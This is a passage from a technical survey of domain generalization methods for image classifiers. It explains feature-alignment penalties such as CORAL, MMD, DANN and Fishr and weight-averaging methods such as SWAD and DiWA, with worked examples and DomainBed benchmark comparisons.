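1. Run a batch of images from each domain through the network and record the $d$ features of every image at a chosen layer.
2. Compute the covariance matrix $C$ of the features in each domain. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries measure how two features vary together.
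3. Compute a penalty from the squared differences between the two matrices.
4. Add the penalty, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, to the classification loss, and update the network to lower the sum.

For domains $A$ and $B$, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{4d^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(C^A_{ij} - C^B_{ij}\big)^2.$$

For domain generalization, the penalty compares the training domains with each other, pair by pair. DomainBed's version also matches the average $\mu$ of each feature. The code in *algorithms/deepCORAL.py source*, adapted from DomainBed, computes

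$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_i\big(\mu^A_i - \mu^B_i\big)^2 + \frac{1}{d^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(C^A_{ij} - C^B_{ij}\big)^2.$$

Suppose the network has two features and each batch has three images. The photographs give the feature values $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,3)$, and the sketches give $(1,5)$, $(2,4)$ and $(3,3)$. Then

$$\mu^A = (2,2),\quad \mu^B = (2,4),\quad C^A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix},\quad C^B = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

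The averages differ by 2 in the second feature, which contributes $(0 + 4)/2 = 2$. The covariance matrices differ by 2 in two of their four entries, which contributes $(0+4+4+0)/4 = 2$. The total penalty is 4. Lowering the second feature of every sketch by 2 would remove the difference in averages, but the covariance difference would remain until the two features rise together in sketches as they do in photographs.

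The network can also reduce the penalty without aligning anything, by shrinking its features. If it divides them all by ten, the penalty falls from 4 to about 0.02, and a classifier with weights ten times as large makes the same predictions. Sun and Saenko point out that, in the extreme case, the network could map every image to a single point, which would make the penalty zero and the features useless. They therefore train with the classification loss and the penalty together, and they set $\lambda$ so that the two losses were roughly equal at the end of training.

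Experiments with the CORAL penalty used photographs of 31 kinds of office objects in three domains. Models were trained on one domain and tested on another. Average accuracy over the six pairs of training and test domains was 72.1% with the penalty and 70.1% without adaptation, but the two-point gain relied on unlabeled images from the test domain.

### Other ways to align

Two distributions can differ even when their averages and covariances match. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that its method, CORAL, captures only second-order statistics. For example, a feature might equal $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability in one domain. In another domain, it might equal 0 three quarters of the time and otherwise $-2$ or $+2$ with equal probability. The feature has average 0 and variance 1 in both domains, so CORAL finds no difference.

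Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such differences. It uses a similarity function $k$ that is 1 for identical features and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\,k(a,a') + \mathbb{E}\,k(b,b') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,b),$$

where $a, a'$ are random examples from one domain and $b, b'$ from the other. It is positive when examples resemble their own domain more than the other one. With $k(a,b) = e^{-(a-b)^2}$, the example above gives $0.51 + 0.60 - 2 \times 0.32 \approx 0.47$. For this choice of $k$, the penalty is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

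Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) replace the formula with a second network, which learns to predict the domain from the features. The main network learns to classify the images while making those predictions fail. If the second network does no better than chance, the features contain no domain information that it can use. The class-conditional form, C-DANN, aligns the features of each class separately, so that the features of cows in photographs match those of cows in sketches.

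Fishr aligns gradients instead of features. For each training example, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which is the direction in which that example pushes them. It then computes the variance $v_d$ of these gradients within each domain $d$ and adds the penalty

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{N}\|v_d - \bar v\|^2,$$

where $\bar v$ is the average of the $v_d$. The loss depends on the label, so Fishr uses label information that CORAL ignores. If one domain has a larger loss than another, its gradients will usually be larger too, so the penalty also pushes the domains toward equal risk. This makes Fishr a close relative of V-REx as well as of CORAL. In the DomainBed experiments, *Fishr* used only the gradients of the last layer, because storing a separate gradient for every image over a whole ResNet-50 takes too much memory.

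### The size of the win

In the 2020 version of DomainBed, with training-domain validation, CORAL averaged 67.2% accuracy over the seven datasets, and standard training (ERM) averaged 67.0%. The other alignment methods scored below ERM: 66.8% for MMD, 66.4% for DANN and 66.1% for C-DANN. The table leaves out the two digit datasets. VLCS contains photographs from four older collections, Terra Incognita has wildlife photographs from cameras at four locations, and DomainNet has 345 classes in six styles.

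| Method | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average of these five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 63.8 |
| CORAL | 77.7 | 86.0 | 68.6 | 46.4 | 41.8 | 64.1 |
| MMD | 76.7 | 85.0 | 67.7 | 49.3 | 39.4 | 63.6 |
| DANN | 78.7 | 84.6 | 65.4 | 48.4 | 38.4 | 63.1 |
| C-DANN | 78.2 | 82.8 | 65.6 | 47.6 | 38.9 | 62.6 |

Later papers usually quote a larger lead for CORAL on these five datasets, 64.6 against 63.3 for ERM. Those figures match the 2021 version of DomainBed, in which ERM did half a point worse than in the first version and CORAL half a point better. Repeating the benchmark was enough to raise CORAL's lead from 0.3 to 1.3 points.

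In the paper that introduced DiWA, *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues reran ERM with milder ranges for the learning rate, weight decay and dropout. They also tried training the last layer first and then the whole network.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
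| ERM, as usually quoted | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| CORAL, as usually quoted | 86.2 | 78.8 | 68.7 | 47.6 | 41.5 | 64.6 |
| ERM, milder ranges | 85.5 | 77.6 | 67.4 | 48.3 | 44.1 | 64.6 |
| ERM, milder ranges, last layer first | 85.9 | 78.1 | 69.4 | 50.4 | 44.3 | 65.6 |

With the milder ranges alone, ERM matches CORAL, and also training the last layer first puts ERM a point ahead. Nearly all of the gain from the milder ranges comes from DomainNet and Terra Incognita. On the other three datasets, CORAL still leads by about a point.

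This comparison is unfair to CORAL, which did not get the milder ranges. Ramé and colleagues trained both methods themselves on one test domain, the art images of Office-Home. CORAL reached 64.4% and ERM 62.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points for ERM. The gap mostly disappeared when they added weight averaging. CORAL may therefore have a small real advantage on Office-Home, where it also beat ERM in every other comparison described here that used the usual ranges, but the results don't support a general advantage of 1.3 points.

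Fishr has the largest average lead in its own comparison, which used oracle selection. It averaged 70.8% over the seven datasets, against 69.2% for CORAL and 68.7% for ERM. About three quarters of its lead over ERM comes from Colored MNIST, where it scored 68.8% and ERM scored 57.8%. On the five datasets without digits, the averages work out to 65.7% for Fishr, 65.6% for CORAL and 65.0% for ERM. Fishr beat ERM on all five, but the difference on PACS was within the margin of error.

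### Where alignment gains and loses most

The adversarial methods do best on VLCS. With oracle selection in the 2020 version of DomainBed, DANN reached 80.1% and C-DANN 80.2%, while ERM reached 77.8%. The *Fishr* comparison shows a similar gap. The advantage is less dependable without test data for tuning. DANN's lead fell to 1.3 points with training-domain validation, and C-DANN finished 2.8 points behind ERM with leave-one-domain-out validation.

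On DomainNet, the largest of the datasets, DANN scored 2.8 points below ERM, C-DANN 2.3 below and MMD 1.8 below. In the *Fishr* comparison, MMD averaged only 23.5% on DomainNet, with a standard error of 9.4 points, so at least one of its runs probably failed. DANN can be unstable too. On rotated digits, where ERM scores 98.0%, DANN scored 89.1% with leave-one-domain-out validation, with a standard error of 5.5 points. Tuning may be part of the problem, because DANN has six settings that ERM lacks, but both methods got 20 random draws of their settings.

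CORAL's largest loss is on Terra Incognita in OoD-Bench, where Ye and colleagues measured 42.6% for ERM, 39.5% for DANN and 38.3% for both CORAL and MMD. On the same dataset in DomainBed's first version, CORAL was only 0.8 points behind ERM and MMD was 2.1 points ahead. Class frequency is an obvious possible cause of the OoD-Bench losses, because each camera photographs a different mix of animals, but it may not fully explain them, since both benchmarks use the same dataset.

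Ye and colleagues used a smaller network (ResNet-18) without dropout and let its normalization layers keep adapting during training. Any of these choices could have changed the result. Unequal class frequencies can harm alignment, but these experiments don't show that they caused the 4.3-point loss.

### Why unequal class frequencies force errors

Alignment makes sense if domains differ only in ways unrelated to the label, such as drawing style or lighting, and if each class makes up the same share of every domain. Removing the differences between domains then loses nothing that helps predict the label. When class frequencies differ, the distribution of good features must differ between domains too.

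Take two hospitals that scan patients for the same disease. In hospital A, 50% of the patients are ill, and in hospital B, 10% are. Suppose the scans reveal the disease perfectly, so a feature that equals 1 for ill patients and 0 for healthy ones would allow error-free diagnosis. Its average is 0.5 in A and 0.1 in B, and its variance is 0.25 in A and 0.09 in B. The CORAL penalty on this ideal feature is

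$$(0.5-0.1)^2 + (0.25-0.09)^2 \approx 0.19,$$

while a feature that equals 0 for everyone has no penalty at all.

Perfect alignment makes errors unavoidable. If the features have the same distribution in both hospitals, any classifier that uses them calls the same share of patients ill in both. Call that share $q$. A hospital in which a share $p$ of patients is ill must then have an error rate of at least $|p - q|$, so

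$$\text{error}_A + \text{error}_B \;\ge\; |0.5 - q| + |0.1 - q| \;\ge\; 0.4.$$

The average error rate over the two hospitals is at least 20%, regardless of the network or the amount of data. With $q = 0.3$, the error rate is at least 20% in each hospital. With $q = 0.5$, it may be zero in hospital A but is at least 40% in B. ERM could reach zero error in both hospitals.

In practice the damage is smaller because the penalty has a finite weight. The errors would also lower accuracy on validation data from the training domains, so tuning on that data would lead to a weak penalty and a model close to ERM. Since training labels are known, a user can also reweight the examples so that each class counts equally in every domain, as Ye and colleagues mention. The ideal feature then has average 0.5 and variance 0.25 in both hospitals, so its penalty is zero.

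Fishr avoids this particular problem without reweighting. A network that predicts every label correctly and confidently has gradients near zero in both hospitals, so the gradient variances match no matter how many patients are ill in each.

### What class-conditional alignment repairs

C-DANN compares ill patients in one hospital with ill patients in the other, and does the same for healthy patients. The ideal feature is always 1 for ill patients and 0 for healthy ones in both hospitals, so it satisfies class-conditional alignment.

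Class-conditional alignment can also detect some spurious features that ordinary alignment misses. On Colored MNIST, about half the digits in each training domain are red, so the color distributions already match. But among digits with label 1, 90% are red in one domain and 80% in the other, so class-conditional alignment penalizes color.

DomainBed's results on the domain with reversed colors fit this, at least with oracle selection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured 29.4% accuracy for CORAL and 29.3% for DANN, about the same as for ERM. C-DANN reached 40.5%, which is still worse than guessing and far worse than IRM. MMD reached 50.2%, about what guessing would give. With the original IRM network and settings, *Fishr* reported 71.2% for its own penalty applied to all the weights and 65.6% for IRM.

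Three problems remain with class-conditional alignment:

- Some features are informative but imperfect. Suppose a mark appears on the scans of 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones in every hospital. The feature is perfectly aligned within each class, but a patient with the mark has an 89% chance of being ill in hospital A and a 47% chance in hospital B. A single classifier can't give the right probability in both.
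- A class can vary for good reasons. If hospital B sees more early cases, its tumors are smaller on average, and alignment within the ill group then discourages the network from using tumor size.
- Class-conditional alignment still misses a spurious feature that behaves the same way in all the training domains, such as a portable machine that both hospitals use for 90% of their ill patients.

The extra label information that C-DANN uses has not helped on photographs. In the 2020 version of DomainBed, C-DANN averaged half a point less than DANN over the five datasets without digits.

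### Alignment in domains the network has not seen

Every penalty in this section compares training domains with each other, so it can succeed completely and still leave the test domain unaligned. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, measured how often this happens by splitting a network's error on unseen domains into four parts:

- The first part is the error on the training domains.
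- The second is the additional error that remains on the unseen domains even after fitting a new last layer to their labels. It is large when the features no longer separate the classes there.
- The third is the further increase when one last layer has to serve both the training and the unseen domains.
- The fourth is the increase from using the last layer that training actually produced.

They also proved that alignment is enough when a network makes no errors on the training domains and each class has the same feature distribution in every training and test domain. The network then makes no errors on the test domains, because an unseen cow has features that the classifier already labels correctly. Checking whether the test domains meet the second condition requires labeled test data.

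The first experiment used a variant of Colored MNIST in which each digit has its own color, and the colors change from domain to domain. All the methods, including ERM, made the training domains indistinguishable, but the unseen domains stayed easy to tell apart. The error usually exceeded 80%, and almost all of it came from the last two parts, because the features still separated the digits in the unseen domains.

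The exception was a method that penalizes statistical dependence between the features and the domain. With a penalty weight near 1, the invariance extended to the unseen domains and the error fell to 9%, the same as in training. With a weight of 0.1 the error stayed above 70%, and with much larger weights the features collapsed. Alignment can therefore produce a large win, but here it required a penalty weight within a narrow range. Galstyan and colleagues had a separate validation domain to help them find that range.

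Their second dataset, Camelyon17, tests tumor detection in patches of lymph node tissue from five hospitals. Its designers balanced the classes across hospitals, so unequal class frequencies cannot explain failures. More invariance did not mean less error. Networks became more invariant as training went on, even with plain ERM, but their features often became worse at separating tumor from healthy tissue in the unseen hospitals.

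Galstyan and colleagues then froze a network that had been pretrained on ImageNet without labels and trained only a linear classifier on top. A simple classifier could easily identify the hospital from these features, yet the test error was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. The two networks differ in pretraining and architecture as well as invariance, so the comparison does not prove that invariance caused the higher error, but it shows that a network can generalize well without aligned features.

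*Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) constructs a more extreme failure for contrastive learning. This method pulls together the features of altered copies of the same image and pushes apart those of different images. In the paper's two-class example, the network reaches the lowest possible contrastive loss and classifies the training domain perfectly, but gets every example in a new domain wrong. The alterations are too weak to make any training example resemble one from the new domain, so training doesn't determine what features the network gives the new examples. With stronger alterations that connect the two domains, accuracy on the new domain rises to 100%.

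Wei and colleagues' method uses strong augmentation, trains the network to give similar features to images of the same class from different domains, and keeps the features close to those of the pretrained network. They report that it beats earlier methods on five standard benchmarks, even without domain labels. The augmentation and pretrained features supply information about unseen domains that aligning the training domains cannot, so the gain does not show that alignment alone helps.

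## Why does weight averaging beat a single training run, and where does it fail?

Weight averaging beats ERM more clearly than feature alignment does. On DomainBed's five non-digit datasets, it beats ERM by about two points even when both use the same training settings, and it needs no new loss function or domain labels. The best explanation is that averaging cancels errors that differ from one training run to the next. On colored digits, nearly all runs make the same error, so averaging does not help.

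### Three ways to average weights

Weight averaging combines several networks into one by averaging their parameters, or weights. An ensemble instead runs all the networks and averages their predictions, which takes more compute with every network added. A weight-averaged network takes the same compute to run as an ordinary one.

The oldest version, stochastic weight averaging (SWA), was not made for domain generalization. Late in training, it saves the weights every few passes through the data, usually fewer than ten times, and averages them. Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, identified two problems with using SWA on DomainBed. Training there is so short that there are few weights to save, and on small datasets such as PACS the network begins to overfit after a few passes, so the late weights are poor ones. Their method, SWAD, changes both the frequency and the timing:

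1. During training, it tracks the loss on held-out data from the training domains.
2. It starts averaging once this loss has stopped falling for three measurements.
3. From then on, it adds the weights from every single training step to the average.
4. It stops once the loss has stayed above 1.3 times its value at the start of averaging for six measurements (1.2 times on VLCS).

Arpit and colleagues use a simpler method, a moving average of the weights from every step between step 100 and the end of training, so there is no window to tune.

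DiWA, the method of Ramé and colleagues, averages the weights of networks from separate training runs instead of from different steps within one run. All the runs start from the same pretrained network but differ in learning rate, weight decay, dropout, random augmentations and data order. DomainBed's hyperparameter search already trains 20 of these networks for each test domain. ERM keeps only the one with the best validation accuracy, while DiWA averages all 20. A larger version averages the 60 networks from three repetitions of the search. A more selective version ranks the 20 networks by validation accuracy and adds each one only if the average gets no worse on the validation data.

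### The size of the win

Cha and colleagues report an average of 66.9% for SWAD over the five datasets, compared with 65.6% for SWA and the usual 63.3% for ERM. The 3.6-point lead over ERM overstates SWAD's advantage, because they trained for 15,000 steps on DomainNet instead of the usual 5,000, which by itself raised ERM's accuracy there from 40.9% to 44.0%. Their own ERM runs averaged 64.2%, so SWAD's lead under equal conditions was 2.7 points. SWAD led on all five datasets, with margins ranging from 1.8 points on VLCS to 3.9 on PACS.

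The same correction applies to DiWA. Its best average, 68.0%, is 4.7 points above the usual ERM figure but only 2.4 points above the best ERM baseline that Ramé and colleagues trained. The table gives their five-dataset averages for two ways of initializing the last layer, which has to be new because each dataset has its own classes.

| Method | Last layer starts random | Last layer trained first |
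|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.6 | 65.6 |
| Moving average of one run | 66.6 | 67.1 |
| DiWA, 20 runs | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| DiWA, 60 runs | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| Ensemble of 20 runs | 67.1 | 67.2 |

Most of the gain comes from averaging within a single run. The moving average beats ERM by 2.0 points in the first column and 1.5 in the second. Averaging 60 runs instead adds another 0.5 and 0.9 points.

SWAD's chosen window also adds little. Over all five datasets, SWAD's mean accuracy of 66.9% is barely above the 66.5% that Arpit and colleagues reported for the moving average, which has no such window. The window did help in tests by Cha and colleagues on PACS and VLCS, where SWAD's mean accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 81.7% when it averaged every step of a fixed window.

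### The explanation from flat minima

Training searches for weights with a low loss. Some of these solutions are sharp, so a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot, while others lie in a wide, flat region where small changes hardly affect it. Cha and colleagues argue that flat solutions generalize better to new domains, because a shift in the data moves the loss surface and a network in the middle of a flat region can still have a low loss after the move.

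Their theorem uses the worst training loss within a distance $\gamma$ of the weights $\theta$:

$$\hat R^{\gamma}(\theta) = \max_{\|\Delta\|\le\gamma} \hat R(\theta + \Delta).$$

This is low only if the whole neighborhood has a low loss. With high probability, the loss in the test domain $T$ satisfies

$$R_T(\theta) \;<\; \hat R^{\gamma}(\theta) + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{d=1}^{N}\mathrm{Div}(d, T) + \text{a term for limited data}.$$

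Here $\mathrm{Div}$ is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that two domains assign to the same set of inputs. The theorem also assumes that the correct label for an input is the same in every domain, which rules out correlation shift.

Their measurements on PACS fit the idea. When they moved the weights a fixed distance in random directions, the loss rose least for SWAD in every test. In plots of the loss surface, ERM's solutions were at the edge of a flat region and the averaged solution was near its center. ERM's validation accuracy also fluctuated a lot during training, so the quality of the checkpoint it ends up with depends partly on luck.

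Ramé and colleagues accept that averaging finds flat solutions but doubt that flatness explains the gain. Their first objection is that flatness and domain shift are separate terms in the bound. A flatter solution lowers the bound by the same amount however much the test domain differs from the training data, so the theorem doesn't explain why averaging should help with domain shift in particular.

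The bound is also too loose to guarantee anything in the cases of interest. If the training domains are photographs and the test domain is pencil sketches, almost any classifier can tell them apart, so $\mathrm{Div}$ is close to its maximum of 2 and the middle term is close to 1. The bound on the test loss is then about 1 or more, which any network satisfies because the loss in the theorem lies between 0 and 1.

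The second objection is empirical. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method that looks for flat solutions directly, by minimizing the worst loss near the current weights. In an experiment by Ramé and colleagues on Office-Home, SAM's solutions were about as flat as those of the moving average, but SAM was less accurate on the unseen domain. The five-dataset results in *SWAD* point the same way:

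| Training method | Without SWAD | With SWAD |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.3 | 66.9 |
| SAM | 64.5 | 65.5 |

Flatness doesn't fully explain why weight averaging works. Combining SAM with averaging finds flatter solutions than either alone, but SAM with SWAD scores 1.4 points lower than SWAD with ordinary training. Similarly, DiWA scores 67.3% on the art images of Office-Home with 20 ordinary runs and 66.7% with 20 SAM runs.

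Both groups suspect the cause is that SAM leaves less variety to average. Cha and colleagues conjecture that it restricts how much the weights vary during training. Ramé and colleagues found that two checkpoints from one run make different errors much less often with SAM than with ordinary training. These results suggest that variety among the averaged networks matters more than flatness, though flatness may still contribute to the gain.

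### The explanation from ensembles

If variety matters, weight averaging should work much like an ensemble. The connection holds when the networks' weights are close together. Let $\theta_m$ be the weights of network $m$ and $\bar\theta$ their average. For a given input, the prediction of network $m$ is approximately

$$f(\theta_m) \approx f(\bar\theta) + \nabla f(\bar\theta)\cdot(\theta_m - \bar\theta),$$

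with an error proportional to the squared distance between $\theta_m$ and $\bar\theta$. When we average this over all $M$ networks, the second term disappears because the deviations from an average add up to zero. The average of the predictions is therefore close to the prediction of the averaged weights.

A network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, and output $ab$ shows when weight averaging works. Networks with weights $(1.0, 2.0)$ and $(1.2, 1.8)$ give outputs of 2.00 and 2.16, which average to 2.08. Their averaged weights, $(1.1, 1.9)$, give 2.09, which is almost the same. But the weights $(1, 2)$ and $(-1, -2)$ both give an output of 2, while their average, $(0, 0)$, gives 0, so averaging can fail even when two networks make identical predictions.

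Ramé and colleagues use this connection to split the expected error into four parts. Suppose the correct answer for an input is $y$, and let $\bar f$ be the average prediction over all the networks that the training procedure might produce. For a single network, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}(y - f)^2 = (y - \bar f)^2 + \mathrm{var},$$

where the first term is the squared bias, the error that the networks share on average. The variance measures how much individual networks differ from $\bar f$.

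Averaging $M$ predictions leaves the bias unchanged, because the expected prediction is still $\bar f$. The variance of the average contains $M$ variance terms and $M(M-1)$ covariance terms, one for each ordered pair of different networks:

$$\frac{1}{M^2}\Big(M\,\mathrm{var} + M(M-1)\,\mathrm{cov}\Big) = \frac{\mathrm{var}}{M} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\mathrm{cov}.$$

The covariance is high when the networks deviate from $\bar f$ in the same direction on the same inputs. Replacing averaged predictions with averaged weights adds the approximation error from before, so the full result is

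$$\mathbb{E}\,(\text{error}) = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\mathrm{var}}{M} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\mathrm{cov} + O(\Delta^2),$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest distance between any network's weights and the average. The last part is the locality term.

For example, suppose the variance is 0.10, the covariance is 0.04, and the weights are so close that the locality term is negligible. With $M = 20$, the variance and covariance terms add up to $0.005 + 0.038 = 0.043$, compared with 0.10 for a single run. Averaging therefore lowers the error by 0.057, whatever the bias is.

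| Squared bias | Error of one network | Error after averaging 20 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.150 | 0.093 | 38% |
| 0.30 | 0.400 | 0.343 | 14% |

Adding more networks would hardly help. Even infinitely many would lower the first error only from 0.093 to 0.090, because the covariance of 0.04 would remain. Lowering the covariance would help more. If the 20 sets of weights came from a single run and had a covariance of 0.08, the first error would be 0.131. DiWA uses separate runs because networks from different runs make more varied errors than checkpoints from the same run.

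When the last layer was trained first, DiWA's average accuracy across five datasets rose from 67.1% with 5 runs to 67.6% with 20 and 68.0% with 60. The 60 runs used three different splits of the data, so extra variety also contributed to the last gain. On the art images of Office-Home, Ramé and colleagues found that the more varied the networks were, the more their average outperformed them individually, and that this effect grew with the number of networks. Averaging runs trained with three different objectives (ERM, CORAL and a method that blends images from different domains) raised accuracy there from 67.7% to 69.1%.

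This account explains more than the flatness account, including the poor results of combining SAM with averaging. But its evidence is narrower than the benchmark results. The variety experiments cover one test domain each from Office-Home and PACS. The decomposition applies to squared error, while the benchmark measures classification accuracy.

### Why the type of shift matters

Averaging can reduce only the part of the error that comes from variance, so how much it helps depends on whether a shift increases bias or variance. Ramé and colleagues connect correlation shift to bias and diversity shift to variance.

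As an example of correlation shift, suppose networks trained on Colored MNIST rely on color and give a red digit label 1 with probability 0.85. In the reversed domain, only 10% of red digits have that label. The gap of 0.75 adds 0.56 to the squared bias. Averaging 20 or 2,000 networks does not reduce this bias, because all the runs learn nearly the same rule from the same data.

Under diversity shift, the training data do not determine what a network should predict for the new inputs, so different runs make different guesses. Ramé and colleagues calculate this for a simplified model of a very wide network. Let $K$ measure the similarity of two inputs, and suppose that each training input $x_i$ has similarity $\lambda$ to itself and almost none to the other training inputs. The variance of the prediction for a new input $x$ is then approximately

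$$\mathrm{var}(x) \approx K(x,x) - \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i K(x, x_i)^2.$$

If $\lambda = 1$ and $K(x,x) = 1$, a test image with similarity 0.6 to two training images has a variance of $1 - 0.72 = 0.28$. If the similarities are 0.1, the variance is 0.98. The average variance over a test set grows with the maximum mean discrepancy between training and test inputs. One of the alignment methods minimizes this same quantity between training domains.

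So the theory predicts that averaging helps under diversity shift, which dominates in the five photographic and drawn datasets, and does little under correlation shift. But averaging can also fail under diversity shift, because in the same analysis bias has a second component for test inputs unlike anything in the training data. If every network mistakes a sketched horse for a dog, averaging will not correct the shared error. Ramé and colleagues suggest pretraining to reduce this component, because it can give sketches and photographs similar features before training on the task begins.

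### The failure on colored digits

Ramé and colleagues tested the prediction on Colored MNIST. The table gives percent accuracy on the reversed domain and averaged over all three test domains. They took the figures for IRM and Fishr from earlier work.

| Method | Reversed domain, training-domain validation | Average, training-domain validation | Reversed domain, oracle selection | Average, oracle selection |
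|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.3 | 51.7 | 21.5 | 55.7 |
| Moving average | 10.0 | 50.3 | 10.2 | 50.4 |
| Ensemble of 20 runs | 9.9 | 51.3 | 9.9 | 51.3 |
| DiWA, all 20 runs | 10.6 | 50.8 | 10.6 | 50.8 |
| DiWA, selected runs | 10.0 | 51.4 | 21.5 | 55.7 |
| IRM | 10.2 | 52.0 | 58.5 | 67.7 |
| Fishr | 10.1 | 52.0 | 58.9 | 68.8 |

Every method gets about 10% accuracy on the reversed domain with training-domain validation, as in DomainBed's own results. With oracle selection, the invariance penalties reach almost 60%, while the moving average and the average of all 20 runs stay at 10%.

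Averaging does worse than ERM under oracle selection because oracle selection lets ERM pick the best of 20 networks on the test domain. That unusual network scores 21.5%, and averaging it with 19 networks that rely on color removes its advantage. The selective version of DiWA keeps only a few networks and therefore matches ERM. These results are consistent with the decomposition, which implies that averaging nearby networks should never raise the expected error above that of a typical member.

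The digit experiment also lacks one of the conditions for averaging weights, because DomainBed's small digit network does not start from ImageNet pretraining. This probably explains part of the losses on the easier domains. When the 90% domain is the test domain, DiWA with all 20 runs scores 69.1%, while the ensemble of the same number of runs scores 71.0%. The lack of pretraining cannot explain the failure on the reversed domain, where the ensemble does just as badly without averaging any weights.

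A result on ImageNet is a partial exception. Cha and colleagues tested SWAD on ImageNet pictures with misleading backgrounds, which is closer to correlation shift than the DomainBed photographs are. Accuracy rose from 8.7% with ERM to 11.8% with SWAD, but the averaged network still got most of the pictures wrong.

### When networks can be averaged

DiWA needs networks that make different errors but have similar weights, and these requirements conflict. Ramé and colleagues found that it works if the runs share a starting point and use a mild range of hyperparameters. In the mild range, the learning rate is 1, 3 or 5 times $10^{-5}$ and the batch size is fixed at 32. In DomainBed's original range, the highest learning rate is about 30 times the lowest, and the batch size also varies. The table shows the effect of each condition on the art images of Office-Home, where a single ERM network scores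 62.9%.

| Same starting last layer | Hyperparameter range | DiWA, 20 runs | Ensemble, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Mild | 67.3 | 66.1 |
| No | Mild | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| Yes | Wide | 56.6 | 64.3 |

In the second row, all the networks still start from the same pretrained weights, and only the new last layer has different random values. This alone lowers DiWA's score by 2.3 points. The ensemble gains 1.4 points from the same change, because it benefits from variety without needing similar weights. In the third row, DiWA falls well below a single ordinary run. Some of that drop comes from bad hyperparameters, which hurt the ensemble too, but DiWA loses much more.

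The mild range works because networks that start from the same pretrained weights and train briefly tend to stay in one region of the loss surface, where the loss remains low along a straight line between any two of them. Their average lies on such a line, or between several of them. Training the last layer first keeps the networks even closer together, because the pretrained layers then receive smaller and less random corrections at the start.

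These conditions mean that a user can't average just any good networks. If two hospitals each trained an accurate classifier from scratch, averaging the weights would probably produce a useless network, though the hospitals could still use the two classifiers as an ensemble.

### Is averaging a domain generalization method?

None of the basic averaging methods uses domain labels to decide what the network should learn. Cha and colleagues acknowledge that SWAD makes little use of domain information. It uses the labels only to put equal numbers of images from each domain in a batch, as DomainBed's ERM does. The basic methods also train with ERM's objective, and averaging changes only which weights the user keeps at the end.

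Weight averaging also improves accuracy on data from the training domains. On PACS, SWAD raised accuracy on new images from the training domains from 96.6% to 97.7% and accuracy on the unseen domain from 85.3% to 87.1%. The gain on the unseen domain is larger in points, but it removes only about an eighth of the errors, compared with about a third on the training domains. SWAD also raised ordinary ImageNet accuracy from 76.5% to 77.0%.

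Still, better accuracy on the training domains does not always carry over to new ones. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised accuracy on the training domains of PACS to 97.6%, almost as high as SWAD's, but lowered accuracy on the unseen domain by 1.5 points. Averaging is therefore a general improvement to training whose gains happen to carry over to unseen domains, unlike those of many other such improvements.

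Teterwak and colleagues count weight averaging as part of standard training. Their ERM++ baseline, published at WACV in 2025, includes the simple moving average. The table shows how its average across five datasets rose as they added one component at a time.

| Component added | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM with adjustable normalization layers | 63.7 |
| Moving average of the weights | 66.0 |
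| Final training on all data, including the validation data | 66.5 |
| Training the last layer first | 67.3 |
| Automatic choice of training length | 67.6 |
| Better pretrained weights | 68.9 |

Averaging gives 2.3 of the 5.2 points, more than any other component. Removing it from the finished recipe also lowers accuracy the most, by 3.0 points to 65.9%, while going back to the older pretrained weights lowers it by 1.3 points.

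More elaborate averaging adds little to this baseline. Teterwak and colleagues tested ERM++ without the final training on all data and got 68.0% with SWAD's window and 67.7% with the simple moving average. Adding DiWA to ERM++ also gave only a small gain, but this probably understates what DiWA can do, because they averaged three runs instead of 20 or 60 to save compute.

The full DiWA procedure takes a lot of computation unless someone has already trained the runs for a hyperparameter search. Teterwak and colleagues estimate that its 60 runs need about 15 times as much computation as a shorter version of ERM++ that reaches 68.4%. However, that version starts from better pretrained weights than DiWA. With the older weights, the complete ERM++ recipe reaches 67.6%, slightly below DiWA's 68.0%.

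It seems right to count weight averaging as standard training in most comparisons, because anyone who can train an ERM network can also keep a running average of its weights, without domain labels or knowledge of the test domain. If a new objective beats a single ERM checkpoint but not an averaged one, its user would do at least as well with averaging, which is simpler.

### Merging networks trained on separate domains

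Domain labels could also help averaging by making the networks more varied. For example, a user could train one network on photographs, another on sketches and a third on paintings, and then average them. Teterwak and colleagues tried this on DomainNet by training a network on the pooled data, continuing to train a separate copy on each domain, and averaging the copies. The averaged network reached 46.1% accuracy, above the 44.1% for ERM but below the 48.0% for the moving average of a single pooled run.

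The merged specialists beat the moving average on one of the six test domains, infographics, by 3.2 points. On sketches they scored 6.1 points lower than the moving average and slightly lower than plain ERM. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that a single domain may contain too little data to train a good specialist. Specialists should make more varied errors than checkpoints from one run, but that variety helps only if the individual networks are good enough.

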